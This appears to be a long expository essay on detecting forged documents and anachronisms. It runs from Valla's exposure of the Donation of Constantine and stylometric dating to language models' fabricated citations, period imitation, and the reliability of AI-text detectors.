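A reader without access to the archive can still check whether everything a document mentions existed on the date it bears. An *anachronism* is a thing, name or usage that did not yet exist on that date. One secure anachronism refutes the claimed date, because nobody writing in 315 could refer to something that began in 381. It also sets the earliest date the document could have been written. A document without anachronisms may still be forged, since a careful forger, or one imitating a recent period, may leave none.

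An apparent anachronism can mislead in two ways. The critic may have a date wrong, like the scholar who rejected a passage of Dickens because it contained "brick-and-mortar". Or an editor may have added the words later, or a scribe may have miscopied the text. As a young man, Valla asked who had written the book of Job, and someone told him that Job had. He asked how Job could have mentioned his own death. The mention of his death is a good reason to think that someone else wrote the ending, but it doesn't settle who wrote the rest.

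### A bishop's seat in an unbuilt city

In the Donation, Constantine places the pope above four other leading churches, those of Alexandria, Antioch, Jerusalem and Constantinople. Later in the decree, he announces that he will move his government to the East and have a city, the future Constantinople, built there in his name. Valla objected that on the supposed date, a few days after Constantine's baptism, the place had no bishop of that rank and was not "named Constantinople, nor founded, nor planned".

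The Donation contradicts itself by placing the pope above the bishop of Constantinople while Constantine still intends to build the city. A reader can spot this with almost no outside knowledge, since a city that doesn't exist has no bishop. Other records help date the forgery. Constantine chose the site in 324 and dedicated the city in 330. A church council ranked its bishop second to Rome's in 381, and another made Jerusalem a patriarchate in 451. The Donation's list of all five patriarchates therefore points to an author writing more than 130 years after the supposed gift.

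The forger also contradicted the Acts of Sylvester, the legend he was rewriting. Valla noted that in the Acts, Constantine founds Constantinople several years after his baptism, following instructions he receives in a dream at Byzantium.

A later scribe could have added Constantinople to the Donation's list of churches to bring it up to date. Scribes did make such additions, and deleting the name would remove the contradiction. But a defender of the Donation would then have to explain other passages in a similar way. The decree grants estates to pay for lamps in the churches of Peter and Paul, which Valla said did not yet exist, and it calls Roman officials satraps, a title they did not have until the eighth century. If later scribes had added all of this, little would remain that anyone could confidently attribute to Constantine.

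### The diadem and the consuls

Some of Valla's other objections are much weaker. In the decree, Constantine hands over his diadem, "of purest gold and precious gems". Valla answered that a diadem was a band of coarse cloth or perhaps silk, and that the forger was thinking of the jewelled gold crowns of later kings. He was right about the diadems of earlier Greek kings, but he had no firm date for the first jewelled diadem, although he had one for the founding of Constantinople. Coins from roughly the last dozen years of Constantine's reign show him in a diadem, often set with jewels. The jewelled diadem is therefore at most slightly too early for the decree's supposed date, so it could not show that the text was written centuries later.

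The date at the end of the decree is a better test. Romans named each year after its two consuls, so anyone with a list of consuls can check a year, much as a librarian can check a journal's volume number. The forger dated the decree 30 March in the year when Constantine was consul for the fourth time, with Gallicanus as his colleague. Constantine's fourth consulship was in 315, but his colleague was Licinius, the emperor in the East. Men named Gallicanus were consuls in 317 and 330, but neither served with Constantine, so the decree's date matches no real year.

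Valla also rejected the date, though without consulting a list of consuls. He found it strange that two men should both be consul for the fourth time together, and stranger still that a leper should accept the office. The first objection would have led him to reject a genuine document from 315, when Constantine and Licinius were both consul for the fourth time. The coincidence was also absent from the original decree, since according to Coleman the best text does not describe Gallicanus as consul for the fourth time.

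### Errors in the copy

Valla worked from a faulty copy of the abridged Donation in Gratian's lawbook. One passage referred to all the people subject to the government of the Roman "church", and Valla asked how Constantine could call them the church's subjects before he had made them so. Better texts have "glory" instead of "church", so the people are subject to the glorious rule of Rome. A copyist had therefore introduced the contradiction that Valla found. His other objection to the passage, that a whole people could hardly have approved a decree within three days, still stands.

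In another passage the emperor grants the Church various household officers, including *concubitores*, "those who sleep together". Valla took them for prostitutes and supposed that Constantine wanted to spare the pope from fear of ghosts at night, but the better texts have a similar Latin word that means guards. Elsewhere Valla misquoted his own copy and then attacked the grammar of the misquotation.

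The Donation is still a forgery, because the better texts also mention Constantinople. But if the decree had been genuine, Valla would have found several false reasons to reject it in the same copy. Comparing copies before blaming the author prevents such false alarms.

Databases of references are copies too, and they contain similar errors. In the conference paper *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) checked references in research on how people learn computing, using records from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher in the field. After removing bad matches, they had 828 references whose listed authors seemed to differ from those in the publisher's record of the cited work. In 229 of these, more than a quarter, the reference in the printed paper was correct and the database's copy of it was wrong. For example, the database had turned the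 surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar", and it often dropped the "et al." from a shortened list of authors. Anyone who accused the citing researchers of inventing those 229 references would have repeated Valla's mistake, even though the PDFs would have shown that the references were correct.

### References that contradict themselves

The details of a reference depend on one another, so an invented reference can contradict itself. If a journal has published one volume a year since 1985, volume 30 appeared in 2014, and a reference to "volume 30, 2019" contains a mistake. The journal *PRX Quantum* began in 2020, so it can't have published an article in 2017. An arXiv preprint's number starts with the year and month of submission, so a preprint dated 2016 can't have a number from February 2018. A DOI should lead to the work named beside it.

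One false reference that Denny and colleagues found cited a paper on online training for computer science teachers. It named four authors and placed the paper on pages 974–980 of the proceedings of the 2023 SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large computing education conference. A reader can check each of these details separately.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does a paper with this title exist? | Yes |
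| Did it appear in these proceedings? | Yes |
| Was the 2023 symposium the 54th, as stated? | Yes, it is annual and the 51st was in 2020 |
| Are the four people its authors? | No, all four are wrong |
| Does any paper start on page 974? | No |

A program that relies mainly on titles could easily accept this reference. Under the scoring formula in the previous section, it would earn 0.60 for the title, nothing for the authors, 0.15 for the year and 0.05 for the venue, and the total of 0.80 would leave it "unresolved". Under the scoring in Naser's audit, it would barely pass as real.

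Another example was harder to catch. It had the right title, conference and DOI for a well-known paper on AI-generated computer code, but listed as authors three prominent researchers who had not written it. The link would lead to the real paper, so a reader would find the error only by comparing the authors.

Denny and colleagues searched 113,588 references published from 2021 to early 2026 and confirmed 30 as fabricated, all from 2025 or 2026. They counted a reference to a real work as fabricated if it contained clearly invented details. Thirteen of the 30 matched no publication, and the other 17 combined a real title with false details. All 17 included at least some invented author names, partly because the program looked for suspicious author lists among references with real titles. It would have missed a reference with the right authors and impossible page numbers.

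A contradiction in a reference also proves less than one in a decree. The Donation cannot be a genuine grant by Constantine if he could not have issued it on any date, but a paper still exists if a reference to it gives the wrong page. Of the 828 suspicious references, 225 had real errors in the author list, and at most 17 of these were confirmed fabrications. Usually the writer had left someone out. One reference omitted two of a paper's six authors, both from the middle of the list, which looks like careless copying. An editor can use contradictions to decide which references to look up, but still has to search for each work to find out whether it exists.

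### Which details models get wrong

When models write references from memory, they are most likely to get the authors wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine small and mid-sized models produce about 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics, then checked each detail against a scholarly catalogue and searched the web in doubtful cases. Every model did worst on authors. The requested citation style made no measurable difference to accuracy, so a neatly formatted reference is no more likely to be right.

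The table compares these results with those of the stronger, search-equipped models in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. The figures for models working from memory are the lowest and highest results when Chen and colleagues asked for 15 references at a time, and the figures for models with search are averages.

| Detail | Correct from memory | Correct with search |
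|---|---|---|
| All authors | 3.4–13.3% | 79.6% |
| Title | 10.9–40.2% | 80.6% |
| Year | 21.5–40.6% | 88.3% |
| Journal or conference | 12.5–38.6% | 87.6% |
| DOI | 6.4–53.5% | 75.5% |
| Volume | Not tested | 83.3% |
| Page numbers | Not tested | 77.5% |
| Issue number | Not tested | 72.0% |

The two columns come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't reflect the effect of search alone. In the search test, the request already contained the title and first author, and many of the titles counted as wrong differed only slightly from the record. Still, a reader who checks a single detail should probably choose the full list of authors, because it is often wrong and easy to compare. It revealed the fabrication in both SIGCSE examples.

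The search-equipped models gave the correct page numbers for 93% of popular papers but only 41% of recent ones. A wrong page number in a citation of a recent paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper is invented.

Errors also come in groups. When a search-equipped model gave the wrong year, it also gave the wrong DOI 91% of the time, which suggests it was describing a different paper or another version of the same one. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* recommends checking the author, year and venue together to detect this. But of the 1,372 references with any error, only 14 had clearly taken three or more details from the wrong source, while 895 had one or two wrong details. The invented SIGCSE reference would have passed two of the three recommended checks.

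Most of these errors are mismatches rather than anachronisms, since models usually give an invented recent article a journal and topic that suit its date. Even if the year is off by two or three, the journal almost always existed then. An anachronism appears only if the false date is earlier than something else in the reference, such as the founding of a new journal or the invention of the method in the title. This can easily happen in references to older work. For example, a 1985 date on an article about chatbot hallucinations would be enough to show that the reference is false.

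### Modern models writing as the past

A language model has far more opportunity for anachronism when someone asks it to write as a person from an earlier period. The 2025 study *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, by Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens, tested this with 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, all taken from books of 1905–1914. Writers of the time often blamed beri-beri on a fungus, for instance, when its cause is a poor diet. One author described a sunrise on the moon as richly coloured, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without air.

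The researchers wrote a question for each passage and had models answer as if writing in that period. Three expert readers then judged whether the answers could have come from 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o, and 80% from versions of GPT-4o-mini trained further on the period passages. The readers agreed 79% of the time, found the task hard and often had to look things up. They also had to decide how prejudiced a writer of 1914 should sound, a question that reference books can't settle.

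In a second test, new experts saw the genuine passage beside three model answers and identified it 56% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But a historian with a suspicious letter seldom has the genuine letter to compare it with. The first test, which the first group of experts found very difficult, is closer to the historian's problem.

Some models' answers revealed knowledge of later events, much as the Donation did. As many as a fifth of their answers included remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that...". The Donation's forger listed the bishop of Constantinople among the leading bishops in a document supposedly written before the city existed.

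Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. In September 2026, *Chronologic*, by a team that includes the same three researchers, tested models on English writing from 1831 to 1930. Nobody at the time could have answered some of the questions, and the model was supposed to decline those. GPT-4o scored 65% and GPT-6 Astra 96% on questions of knowledge and inference, which included the ones to decline. A program that estimates dates from style placed GPT-4o's answers about 79 years too late on average, and Astra's about four.

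Language models' imitations of period writing still aren't fully convincing. When asked to write a passage to suit a particular author and time, the best model scored about 72, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. The models tended to exaggerate whatever seems old-fashioned today, filling dialogue with unsuitable "thees" and "thous" or making women excessively pious. Models that reason before answering chose the genuine passage over their own weak answer 71% to 84% of the time. A forger could therefore have a model review its own drafts, though the models in the test had a genuine passage for comparison.

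### Models that have read only old books

Some researchers avoid hindsight by training a model from scratch on texts from before a chosen date, called its cutoff. They want to study how people wrote at the time, or what they could have foreseen. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), one of the largest such models is Talkie, trained on 260 billion words and word fragments of English published before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish, mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

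In principle, a model trained only on texts from before a cutoff date can't mention anything later except by coincidence, so historians couldn't detect its forgeries by looking for anachronisms. Underwood and his colleagues trained a small model on books from 1880 to 1914 and called this the only method "guaranteed to be free of anachronism". Later projects have shown that the guarantee depends on the training texts being dated correctly, and they often aren't.

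*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how later material gets into models trained on old texts. Scanned books contain modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' notes. TimeCapsule, a model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie, a model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the American president of 1936. Teaching a model to answer questions can add more modern material, because developers usually have a current model write the example answers. Luo and colleagues instead built their answers from old documents, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of common ones such as "the" and "this".

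Classical Chinese is harder because the main digital collections don't give publication dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, the resulting model continued with the next, which began in the 1850s. When asked about the "fire-wheel carriage", an old word for a train, it answered that people now call this a train.

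Liu then used anachronisms to clean the collection, but an anachronism may be a later addition to a genuine work, as defenders of the Donation could have argued. An old book may have a preface from 1890, for example, and discarding the whole book would waste genuine text. Liu therefore deleted single paragraphs that contained late reign names, publishers' names or the names of modern scholars, and discarded a book only if such signs were frequent. Five late reign names were enough to discard a book. This method also produced false alarms, because the characters for one reign name, Tongzhi, also occur in ordinary phrases. They still appear more than 2,300 times in the cleaned text.

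After the cleaning, most of the listed names had disappeared, but this showed only that the program had deleted what Liu told it to delete. Liu therefore searched again for signs that the program had not used, and found at least four whole books that seem to date from after 1840, one of which mentions the Taiping war of the 1850s and 60s. A medical classic also still contained 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924. None of Liu's tests of the finished model had revealed this material. Neither a forger using such a model nor a critic could be sure whether it would produce anachronisms.

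Even a perfect training cutoff excludes only material written after it. Talkie was trained on books from the 1920s, so it can put something from that decade into a letter dated 1850. In *Chronologic*, the version of Talkie trained to answer questions wrote in a style about 13 years too late on average, and it was much worse than the leading commercial models at matching a passage to its author and time. A forger who wanted a letter from 1867 would need a model with a cutoff close to that year. Such a model would have less text to learn from and would probably write less well.

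A model trained only on texts from before 1868 could still get ordinary facts wrong. For example, it could write a letter in which Victor Hugo strolls through the 1867 Paris Exposition. Even if everything he described had really been on display, the letter would be false, because Hugo spent that year in exile on the island of Guernsey. A historian could refute it by checking where Hugo was.

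## Dating and attributing a text by its language

Wording can reveal a forgery even when every fact in the document is right. Words come into use, change their meaning and fall out of use, so a text's vocabulary and grammar depend partly on when and where its author learned to write.

Historians use a text's language for two tasks. To show that the text does not come from its claimed date, they need only one word or usage that is certainly too late. To find out when and where it was written, they must show that writers of one time and place used the same language and that writers elsewhere did not. In 1440 Valla used the Donation's language to show that it did not come from its claimed date, but historians still disagree about when and where it was written.

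### Satraps at Constantine's court

In the decree, Constantine makes his gift jointly with "all our satraps", the senate and the people of Rome. Satraps were provincial governors in the Persian empire. Valla asked who had ever heard of satraps in a Roman council, and could not remember reading of one even in the provinces. He was a good judge of this, since he was working on a long guide to how classical authors used Latin words.

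Valla was slightly wrong about the provinces. Wolfram Brandes, a historian of Byzantium, points out in an appendix to Fried's *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (2007) that Rome did have a few satraps in Armenia until the emperor Justinian abolished their offices in 536. But they ruled on a distant frontier, and the decree puts satraps beside the senate in Rome. *The Donation of Constantine*, an online commentary on Valla's arguments, accepts his argument about satraps but adds that a defender could blame a corrupt text. That defence is hard to sustain, because the full decree mentions satraps in three places.

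Valla was less successful with the word *seu*. The decree gives the pope all the provinces "of Italy *seu* the western regions". In classical Latin *seu* means "or", so Constantine would be giving away either Italy or the West without saying which. Valla took this as a blunder and as more proof that the writer knew no Latin. But in the eighth century, papal clerks regularly used *seu* to mean "and".

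Valla compared the decree's Latin with that of the best classical authors, so he saw every later usage as the same kind of mistake. This was enough to show that no secretary of Constantine's had written it. But using such details to identify a text's origin requires knowing who wrote that way, just as a reader has to know where people say "gotten" to guess from it that a writer is American. Valla knew classical usage extremely well but had no comparable knowledge of eighth-century Latin, so he could not use the later usages to date the decree.

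He also lacked the texts he needed to acquire it. The papal letters that best match the decree's language survive in a single ninth-century manuscript, which once belonged to an archbishop of Cologne, and nobody printed them until 1613. His copy of the decree was also missing some of the evidence. The full text calls the senate *synclitus*, a Greek word that the popes' clerks used. The abridged version in Gratian's lawbook replaces the phrase containing that word with *ex nostro indicto*, "by our decree", which doesn't help date the text.

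### Matching the decree to the popes' letters

By the nineteenth century, scholars had printed and dated most of the surviving papal letters. In 1889 the German historian Paul Scheffer-Boichorst compared the Donation with them phrase by phrase. Coleman lists his results, together with those of a few other scholars. The table shows some of the most useful words.

| Word | Classical usage | Use in the Donation |
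|---|---|---|
| *satrapae* | Persian governors | Constantine's nobles |
| *banda* | Not used; a banner was a *vexillum* | Banners |
| *seu* | Or | And |
| *retro* | Back, or in the past | In the future |
| *synclitus* | Not used; the senate was the *senatus* | The senate |

An ordinary word can also help if it appears in an unusual phrase. *Firmus* meant "firm" in every period, but the decree calls St Peter and the popes "firm patrons" before God. This phrase also pointed Scheffer-Boichorst to the papal chancery, the office that wrote the popes' letters, in the 750s and 760s.

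Scheffer-Boichorst's best evidence that the Donation was forged in the eighth century came from phrases that were in fashion for only a short time. The Donation greets the bishops as *deo amabiles*, "dear to God". He found this compliment a few times in letters of the 740s and early 750s, most often under Paul I, who was pope from 757 to 767, and never after about 780. The Donation also calls Christ "one of the same holy Trinity", and the only parallel he knew was in the records of a council held in Rome in 769. He concluded that somebody in the papal chancery had written the Donation, most probably under Paul I.

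This kind of dating relies on an argument from silence, because the earliest known use of a phrase is only the earliest that anyone has found. Hermann Grauert argued that one formula, about signing a document with one's own hands, did not appear before 840, but Scheffer-Boichorst found it in a document from Paul I's reign. Heinrich Brunner dated the decree to between 813 and 816, partly because it opens by invoking the "holy and undivided Trinity", a phrase he thought was later than the eighth century. Scheffer-Boichorst found it in a profession of faith that new popes had been making since the late seventh century.

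Also, many of the parallels come from a single collection of letters, and a forger who had read it could have taken them all from there. They therefore don't count as separate evidence, as they would if they appeared in unrelated sources from Rome.

### Rome or the Frankish empire

Johannes Fried, a German medievalist, bases a different theory on this objection. He argues that the forger worked in the Frankish empire, north of the Alps, between about 830 and 833. At that time, some of the empire's most powerful churchmen were in revolt against Emperor Louis the Pious and wanted the pope's support. Fried suspects Hilduin, abbot of Saint-Denis near Paris, and Wala, abbot of Corbie in northern France, but admits that the evidence does not identify the author.

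The letters of Paul I that resemble the Donation survive only because the Frankish king Charlemagne had them copied into a collection in 791. Hilduin, as head of Louis's chapel, could have read that collection. A forger at the Frankish court who wanted his text to sound like an old Roman document therefore had suitable models available. On this view, the shared phrases show what the forger had read but don't establish where he worked.

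Fried also has evidence that does not depend on these letters. The separate manuscripts of the decree and the first writers to mention it are Frankish, and no eighth-century pope is known for certain to have used it, even when negotiating with Frankish kings over land. The decree calls the pope's residence the "Lateran palace", a name Fried first finds under Leo III, who became pope in 795. Its titles for Constantine resemble Charlemagne's titles in a document of 806 that divided his empire among his sons. Fried argues that the forger borrowed from this document, whereas earlier scholars thought the document borrowed from the decree.

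*Johannes Fried, Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (2011), a review on a blog about medieval forgeries, disputes several of these points. Both writers could have taken the titles from late Roman imperial letters, in which case neither borrowed from the other. The reviewer adds that a forger in the ninth-century Frankish empire would have been reckless to give Constantine distinctive titles from a well-known document of 806. Fried also argues that the decree's word for the pope's headwear, *frygium*, is Frankish. But only three early texts name this headwear, each with a different word, and the Frankish examples come from the eleventh century or later.

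Both sides now cite the word "satraps" as evidence. Scheffer-Boichorst connected it with Rome because it appears in a letter by Pope Paul I from 758 and in the official life of an earlier pope, Zachary. Brandes found that both passages refer to nobles of the Lombards, who ruled much of Italy and often threatened Rome. He doubts that a Roman would have used a word for Lombards to describe Constantine's own court. Writers north of the Alps and in England used it more freely. A king of Wessex, for example, greeted a German bishop on behalf of himself, his bishops and his "satraps".

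The reviewer answers that neither Roman passage uses the word as an insult, and that the Latin Bible, which every cleric knew, uses it loosely for nobles. This seems right. Two passages are too few to show how people in Rome normally used the word, so they can't support either theory. They also undermine the claim, repeated in the online commentary on Valla, that *satraps* became a term for high officials at Rome in the mid-eighth century.

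Small words can be useful evidence of who wrote a text, since an imitator is more likely to copy a striking phrase than a conjunction. The use of *seu* for "and" is good evidence against Constantine's authorship, but it is almost no help in determining whether the forger was in Rome or Saint-Denis, because Frankish writers of the period also used the word this way.

The reviewer concludes that the evidence for eighth-century Rome is weak and the evidence for the ninth-century Franks weaker still. The review also notes that Fried's theory was partly anticipated by Schafer Williams, who attributed the decree to the makers of the Pseudo-Isidorian Decretals in 1964. The older date is still in use so far, and d'Avray (2025) keeps it in the title of *The Donation of Constantine and Its Afterlife (750–800 and 1236)*. Rome remains the more common attribution, though some scholars who accept an early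 date also prefer Saint-Denis. Every date in the dispute is more than four hundred years after Constantine's death, so the dispute does not affect Valla's conclusion.

### Counting the commonest words

*Stylometry* is the statistical study of style, usually to find out who wrote a text. Most methods count very common words, such as the Latin for "and", "in" and "not". Writers use these without much thought, whatever the subject, whereas a word such as "satrap" depends on the topic and is easy to copy.

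John Burrows, an Australian literary scholar, introduced a widely used measure called Delta in 2002. For each common word, the program works out how far a text's rate is from the average of all the texts being compared, in standard deviations:

z = (rate in this text − average rate) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose *et*, "and", makes up 4% of the words in an average text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A disputed text with 5% has a z-score of 2, and a candidate author with 3.5% has a z-score of −1, so they differ by 3 on this word. Delta is the average size of these differences over a hundred or more words. The candidate with the lowest Delta has the most similar style, but the real author may not be among the candidates.

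The *Historia Augusta*, a collection of imperial biographies with many invented sources, has been hard to attribute by its language. In 1979 Ian Marriott published a computer study, based partly on sentence length, that supported Dessau's theory of a single author. David Sansone objected in 1990 that modern editors had supplied the punctuation, so Marriott had partly measured the editors' habits. Several studies in the 1990s counted words instead and found signs of more than one author, although most historians believed there was only one.

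Justin Stover and Mike Kestemont returned to the problem in *The Authorship of the Historia Augusta* (2016). They used two methods, one of which tests whether two texts are more alike than either is to a set of unrelated texts. They concluded that the choice between one author and several was too simple. The style varies among the lives, but in ways that fit what historians already thought about how the collection was put together. A single writer who copied long passages from different books would produce a text in several styles. The differences found by computer were therefore real, but it was a mistake to assume that each one meant another author.

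Much of the Donation's wording is not the forger's own, because the forger copied from the Acts of Sylvester. The text is also short. In *Does Size Matter?* (2015), Maciej Eder found that reliable attribution took about 2,500 words of Latin prose and about 5,000 words of an English novel. The whole Donation, including the copied passages, is only slightly longer than the Latin minimum. A reference in a modern paper has perhaps 25 words, nearly all of which are names, numbers or part of a title.

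### Dating with statistics and neural networks

Computers can also do something close to what Scheffer-Boichorst did by hand. Medieval England produced at least a million undated property deeds. In *Dating Medieval English Charters* (2012), Gelila Tilahun, Andrey Feuerverger and Michael Gervers used deeds of known date to measure how the popularity of words and phrases rose and fell. Their program then estimated when an undated deed was written from its mixture of phrases. This works well for deeds because clerks repeated the same formulas until new ones replaced them.

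Neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, can learn such patterns without being given a list of phrases. Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues trained one, Ithaca, on ancient Greek inscriptions in 2022 and another, Aeneas, on about 176,000 Latin inscriptions in 2025. The table gives both networks' results on inscriptions left out of their training.

| Network | Language | Correct region | Average error in date |
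|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaca (2022) | Greek | 71%, from 84 regions | About 30 years |
| Aeneas (2025) | Latin | 72%, from 62 Roman provinces | About 13 years |

These are impressive results for texts that are often short and broken. The error is the distance between the estimate and the range of dates historians had given an inscription, or zero if the estimate falls inside that range. If historians have misdated a whole class of inscriptions, the network will learn the same mistake.

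Aeneas gives a probability for each decade instead of a single date. Historians disagree about the date of the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. For this text, the network produced two peaks, a smaller one in the last decade BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20, which match the two main positions in the debate. Aeneas also lists similar inscriptions, so historians can check the reasons for an estimate, much as readers of Scheffer-Boichorst could look up the letters he cited.

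Neither network could settle where the Donation comes from. The decree is not an inscription, and the Latin inscriptions used to train Aeneas stop in the eighth century, before Fried's date. Fried's main objection would remain even with a better collection of training texts. If a forger in 830 copied phrases from letters of the 760s, a program that matches phrases should date the forgery to the 760s.

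Language models make this problem worse because they excel at imitation. As the previous section showed, the best models can now match a period's style to within a few years on average, although a historian might still detect the imitation from a small error of usage.

### A classifier that reads only the reference

A reference is too short for stylometry, but it has measurable features. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser trained a classifier to separate real references from hallucinated ones without looking them up. It uses 27 features of the reference's text, such as the number of words in the title, the number of authors, whether "et al." appears, how recent the year is and whether the DOI has a valid format. The best version combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

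Naser reports the results as *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hallucinated reference a higher score for being fake than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. AUC has the advantage of not depending on how many of the references are fake, or on the score the user chooses as the cutoff for calling a reference fake.

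When the training data included references from all ten models, the AUC was 0.876, so the classifier ranked about seven pairs in eight correctly. Naser then left out each model in turn, training the classifier on the other nine and testing it on the one left out. The average AUC fell to 0.834, or about five pairs in six. The results ranged from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672, or about two pairs in three, for Kimi K2.5. The results for left-out models are more useful to someone checking a suspicious reference, who usually doesn't know which model wrote it, if any did.

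The clearest differences were in the author lists. References labeled hallucinated had 1.81 authors on average, compared with 2.07 for those labeled real, and only 5% included "et al.", compared with 22%. The references labeled hallucinated were also slightly more recent. None of these features is much use alone. The best, the age of the work, has an AUC of 0.619.

Flawed labels make all these results harder to interpret. Many of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated probably refer to real works, so the classifier largely learned to separate references that closely match a database record from those that match less well. The labels also depend on the features. A reference's authors and year counted towards the score used to label it real or hallucinated, so a real paper with garbled authors was more likely to be labelled hallucinated. The classifier could then use the odd author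 list to predict the label.

Two features of the test may also have made the task easier. The models often repeated references to famous papers, so the same reference could appear in both the training and the test data. Some of the real references came from lists given to the models. If those lists abbreviated the authors with "et al.", the classifier may have learned to recognise their format.

Naser suggests using the classifier as a first filter, and estimates that this would avoid 40% to 60% of database searches. This could help a company that processes millions of references. It would save an editor with one paper very little time, since the median search in Naser's audit took 1.2 seconds per reference.

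A flag would be weak evidence in any case. The best version was 79% accurate, while labelling every reference real would have been 58% accurate. If it caught 79% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 21% of genuine references, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct at the rate of fabrication estimated for arXiv. It might do worse on real papers, because Naser trained and tested it only on references written by language models.

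Valla's argument was so strong because nobody in Constantine's chancery could have written eighth-century Latin. The method is weaker against AI-fabricated references because no wording is impossible in a reference to an existing work. A real paper can have two authors, a recent date and a dull title.

### Why a prose detector cannot check a reference

Many detectors of AI-written prose rely on *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a passage's words are according to a language model. Suppose a model gives the three words of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The phrase's perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Text written by a model tends to have low perplexity, because models usually pick words to which they assign a high probability.

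Binoculars, a free detector from 2024, improves on this by using two similar models. It divides how unlikely the text is according to one model by how unlikely the other model's predictions are according to that same model. This accounts for subjects that make any writer's next word harder to guess.

None of this shows whether a cited work exists, since a person can make up a reference and a model can copy a real one correctly. Perplexity may even be misleading, because a reference to a famous paper is very predictable to a model and could easily score lower than an invented reference to an obscure article. GPTZero sells a prose detector, but its citation checker, discussed earlier, works by looking for the source.

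Prose detectors may still help decide which papers to check, given the link mentioned earlier between signs of AI writing and unmatched references. But many researchers use a chatbot only to correct their English, and their references may be good.

The error rates of AI-text detectors depend heavily on the detector and the writer. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they flagged hardly any essays by American schoolchildren. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their prose more predictable.

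The best commercial detectors have since become much more accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 passages written by people and on machine-written versions of them. The passages included news articles, reviews and extracts from novels. The table summarises the results.

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
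|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Almost none in medium and long passages | Almost none in medium and long passages |
| GPTZero | About 1% or less in longer passages | About half or more after a program disguised the text |
| An open-source detector based on RoBERTa | 30–69% | Not useful with so many false alarms |

The fourth detector, Originality.ai, was also accurate on longer passages and weaker on very short ones. These rates are for passages that either a person or a model wrote in full. They don't show how well a detector handles writing full of quotations and fixed phrases, or a draft that a person wrote and a model revised, which is common in research papers.

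### Seeing forgery in genuine texts

Jean Hardouin, one of Lee's pseudohistorians, was a French Jesuit who died in 1729. He was among the most learned scholars of his day, an editor of Pliny's *Natural History* and an expert on ancient coins. He claimed that a group of medieval monks had forged most texts from before 1300.

Hardouin had reason to be suspicious, since ancient authors often disagree with coins and with one another, and medieval writers had certainly forged documents. But he accepted only a handful of classical works as genuine, among them Pliny's encyclopedia and Virgil's farming poem, the *Georgics*, and judged everything else by how well it agreed with these works and with his coins. By this test he rejected Virgil's *Aeneid* and Horace's *Odes*. Because his sample was so small, he mistook ordinary differences between authors, subjects and types of poem for signs of fraud.

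A similar mistake spread quickly in 2026. On 25 May, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a 42,000-word encyclical, or official letter, on AI. Within days, a widely shared analysis classed 46% of it as machine-written. The most memorable evidence was that the letter contained 127 em dashes, which chatbots are known for overusing, while Pope Francis's 2024 encyclical, *Dilexit Nos*, contained none.

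Source Library's *Did an AI Write the Pope's AI Encyclical?* (2026), a research note written with AI assistance, compared that encyclical with seven earlier ones. It counted en dashes as well as em dashes, which is why its dash count for *Dilexit Nos* is not zero.

| Encyclical | Pope | Year | Dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spe Salvi* | Benedict XVI | 2007 | 8.03 |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Leo XIV | 2026 | 3.14 |
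| *Caritas in Veritate* | Benedict XVI | 2009 | 2.71 |
| *Fides et Ratio* | John Paul II | 1998 | 2.42 |
| *Fratelli Tutti* | Francis | 2020 | 1.07 |
| *Dilexit Nos* | Francis | 2024 | 0.83 |
| *Laudato Si'* | Francis | 2015 | 0.61 |
| *Rerum Novarum* | Leo XIII | 1891 | 0.00 |

*Spe Salvi* came out fifteen years before ChatGPT and has more than twice as many dashes for its length as Leo's letter. The original comparison made Leo's rate look high only because Francis seldom used dashes. Source Library goes a little far in calling Leo's rate unremarkable, since it is the second highest of the eight, and without *Spe Salvi* the average for the earlier letters falls from 2.24 to about 1.3. But the table shows that a pope's letter can contain this many dashes without AI.

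Source Library also ran the Binoculars method on every numbered paragraph. The paragraphs that looked most machine-like were chains of quotations from earlier popes and councils, joined by phrases such as "for this reason". These quotations and formulas appear many times in the models' training data, which makes them easy to predict. The Donation's legal phrases might well look machine-like to a detector for the same reason.

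Source Library also compared Leo's letter with Francis's *Dilexit Nos*, using a measure like AUC. A random paragraph of Leo's letter scored as more machine-like than a random paragraph of Francis's 51% of the time in English and 55% in Italian. Neither figure differs significantly from chance. On average, Leo's paragraphs also scored closer to Francis's than to sixteen imitation paragraphs by Claude.

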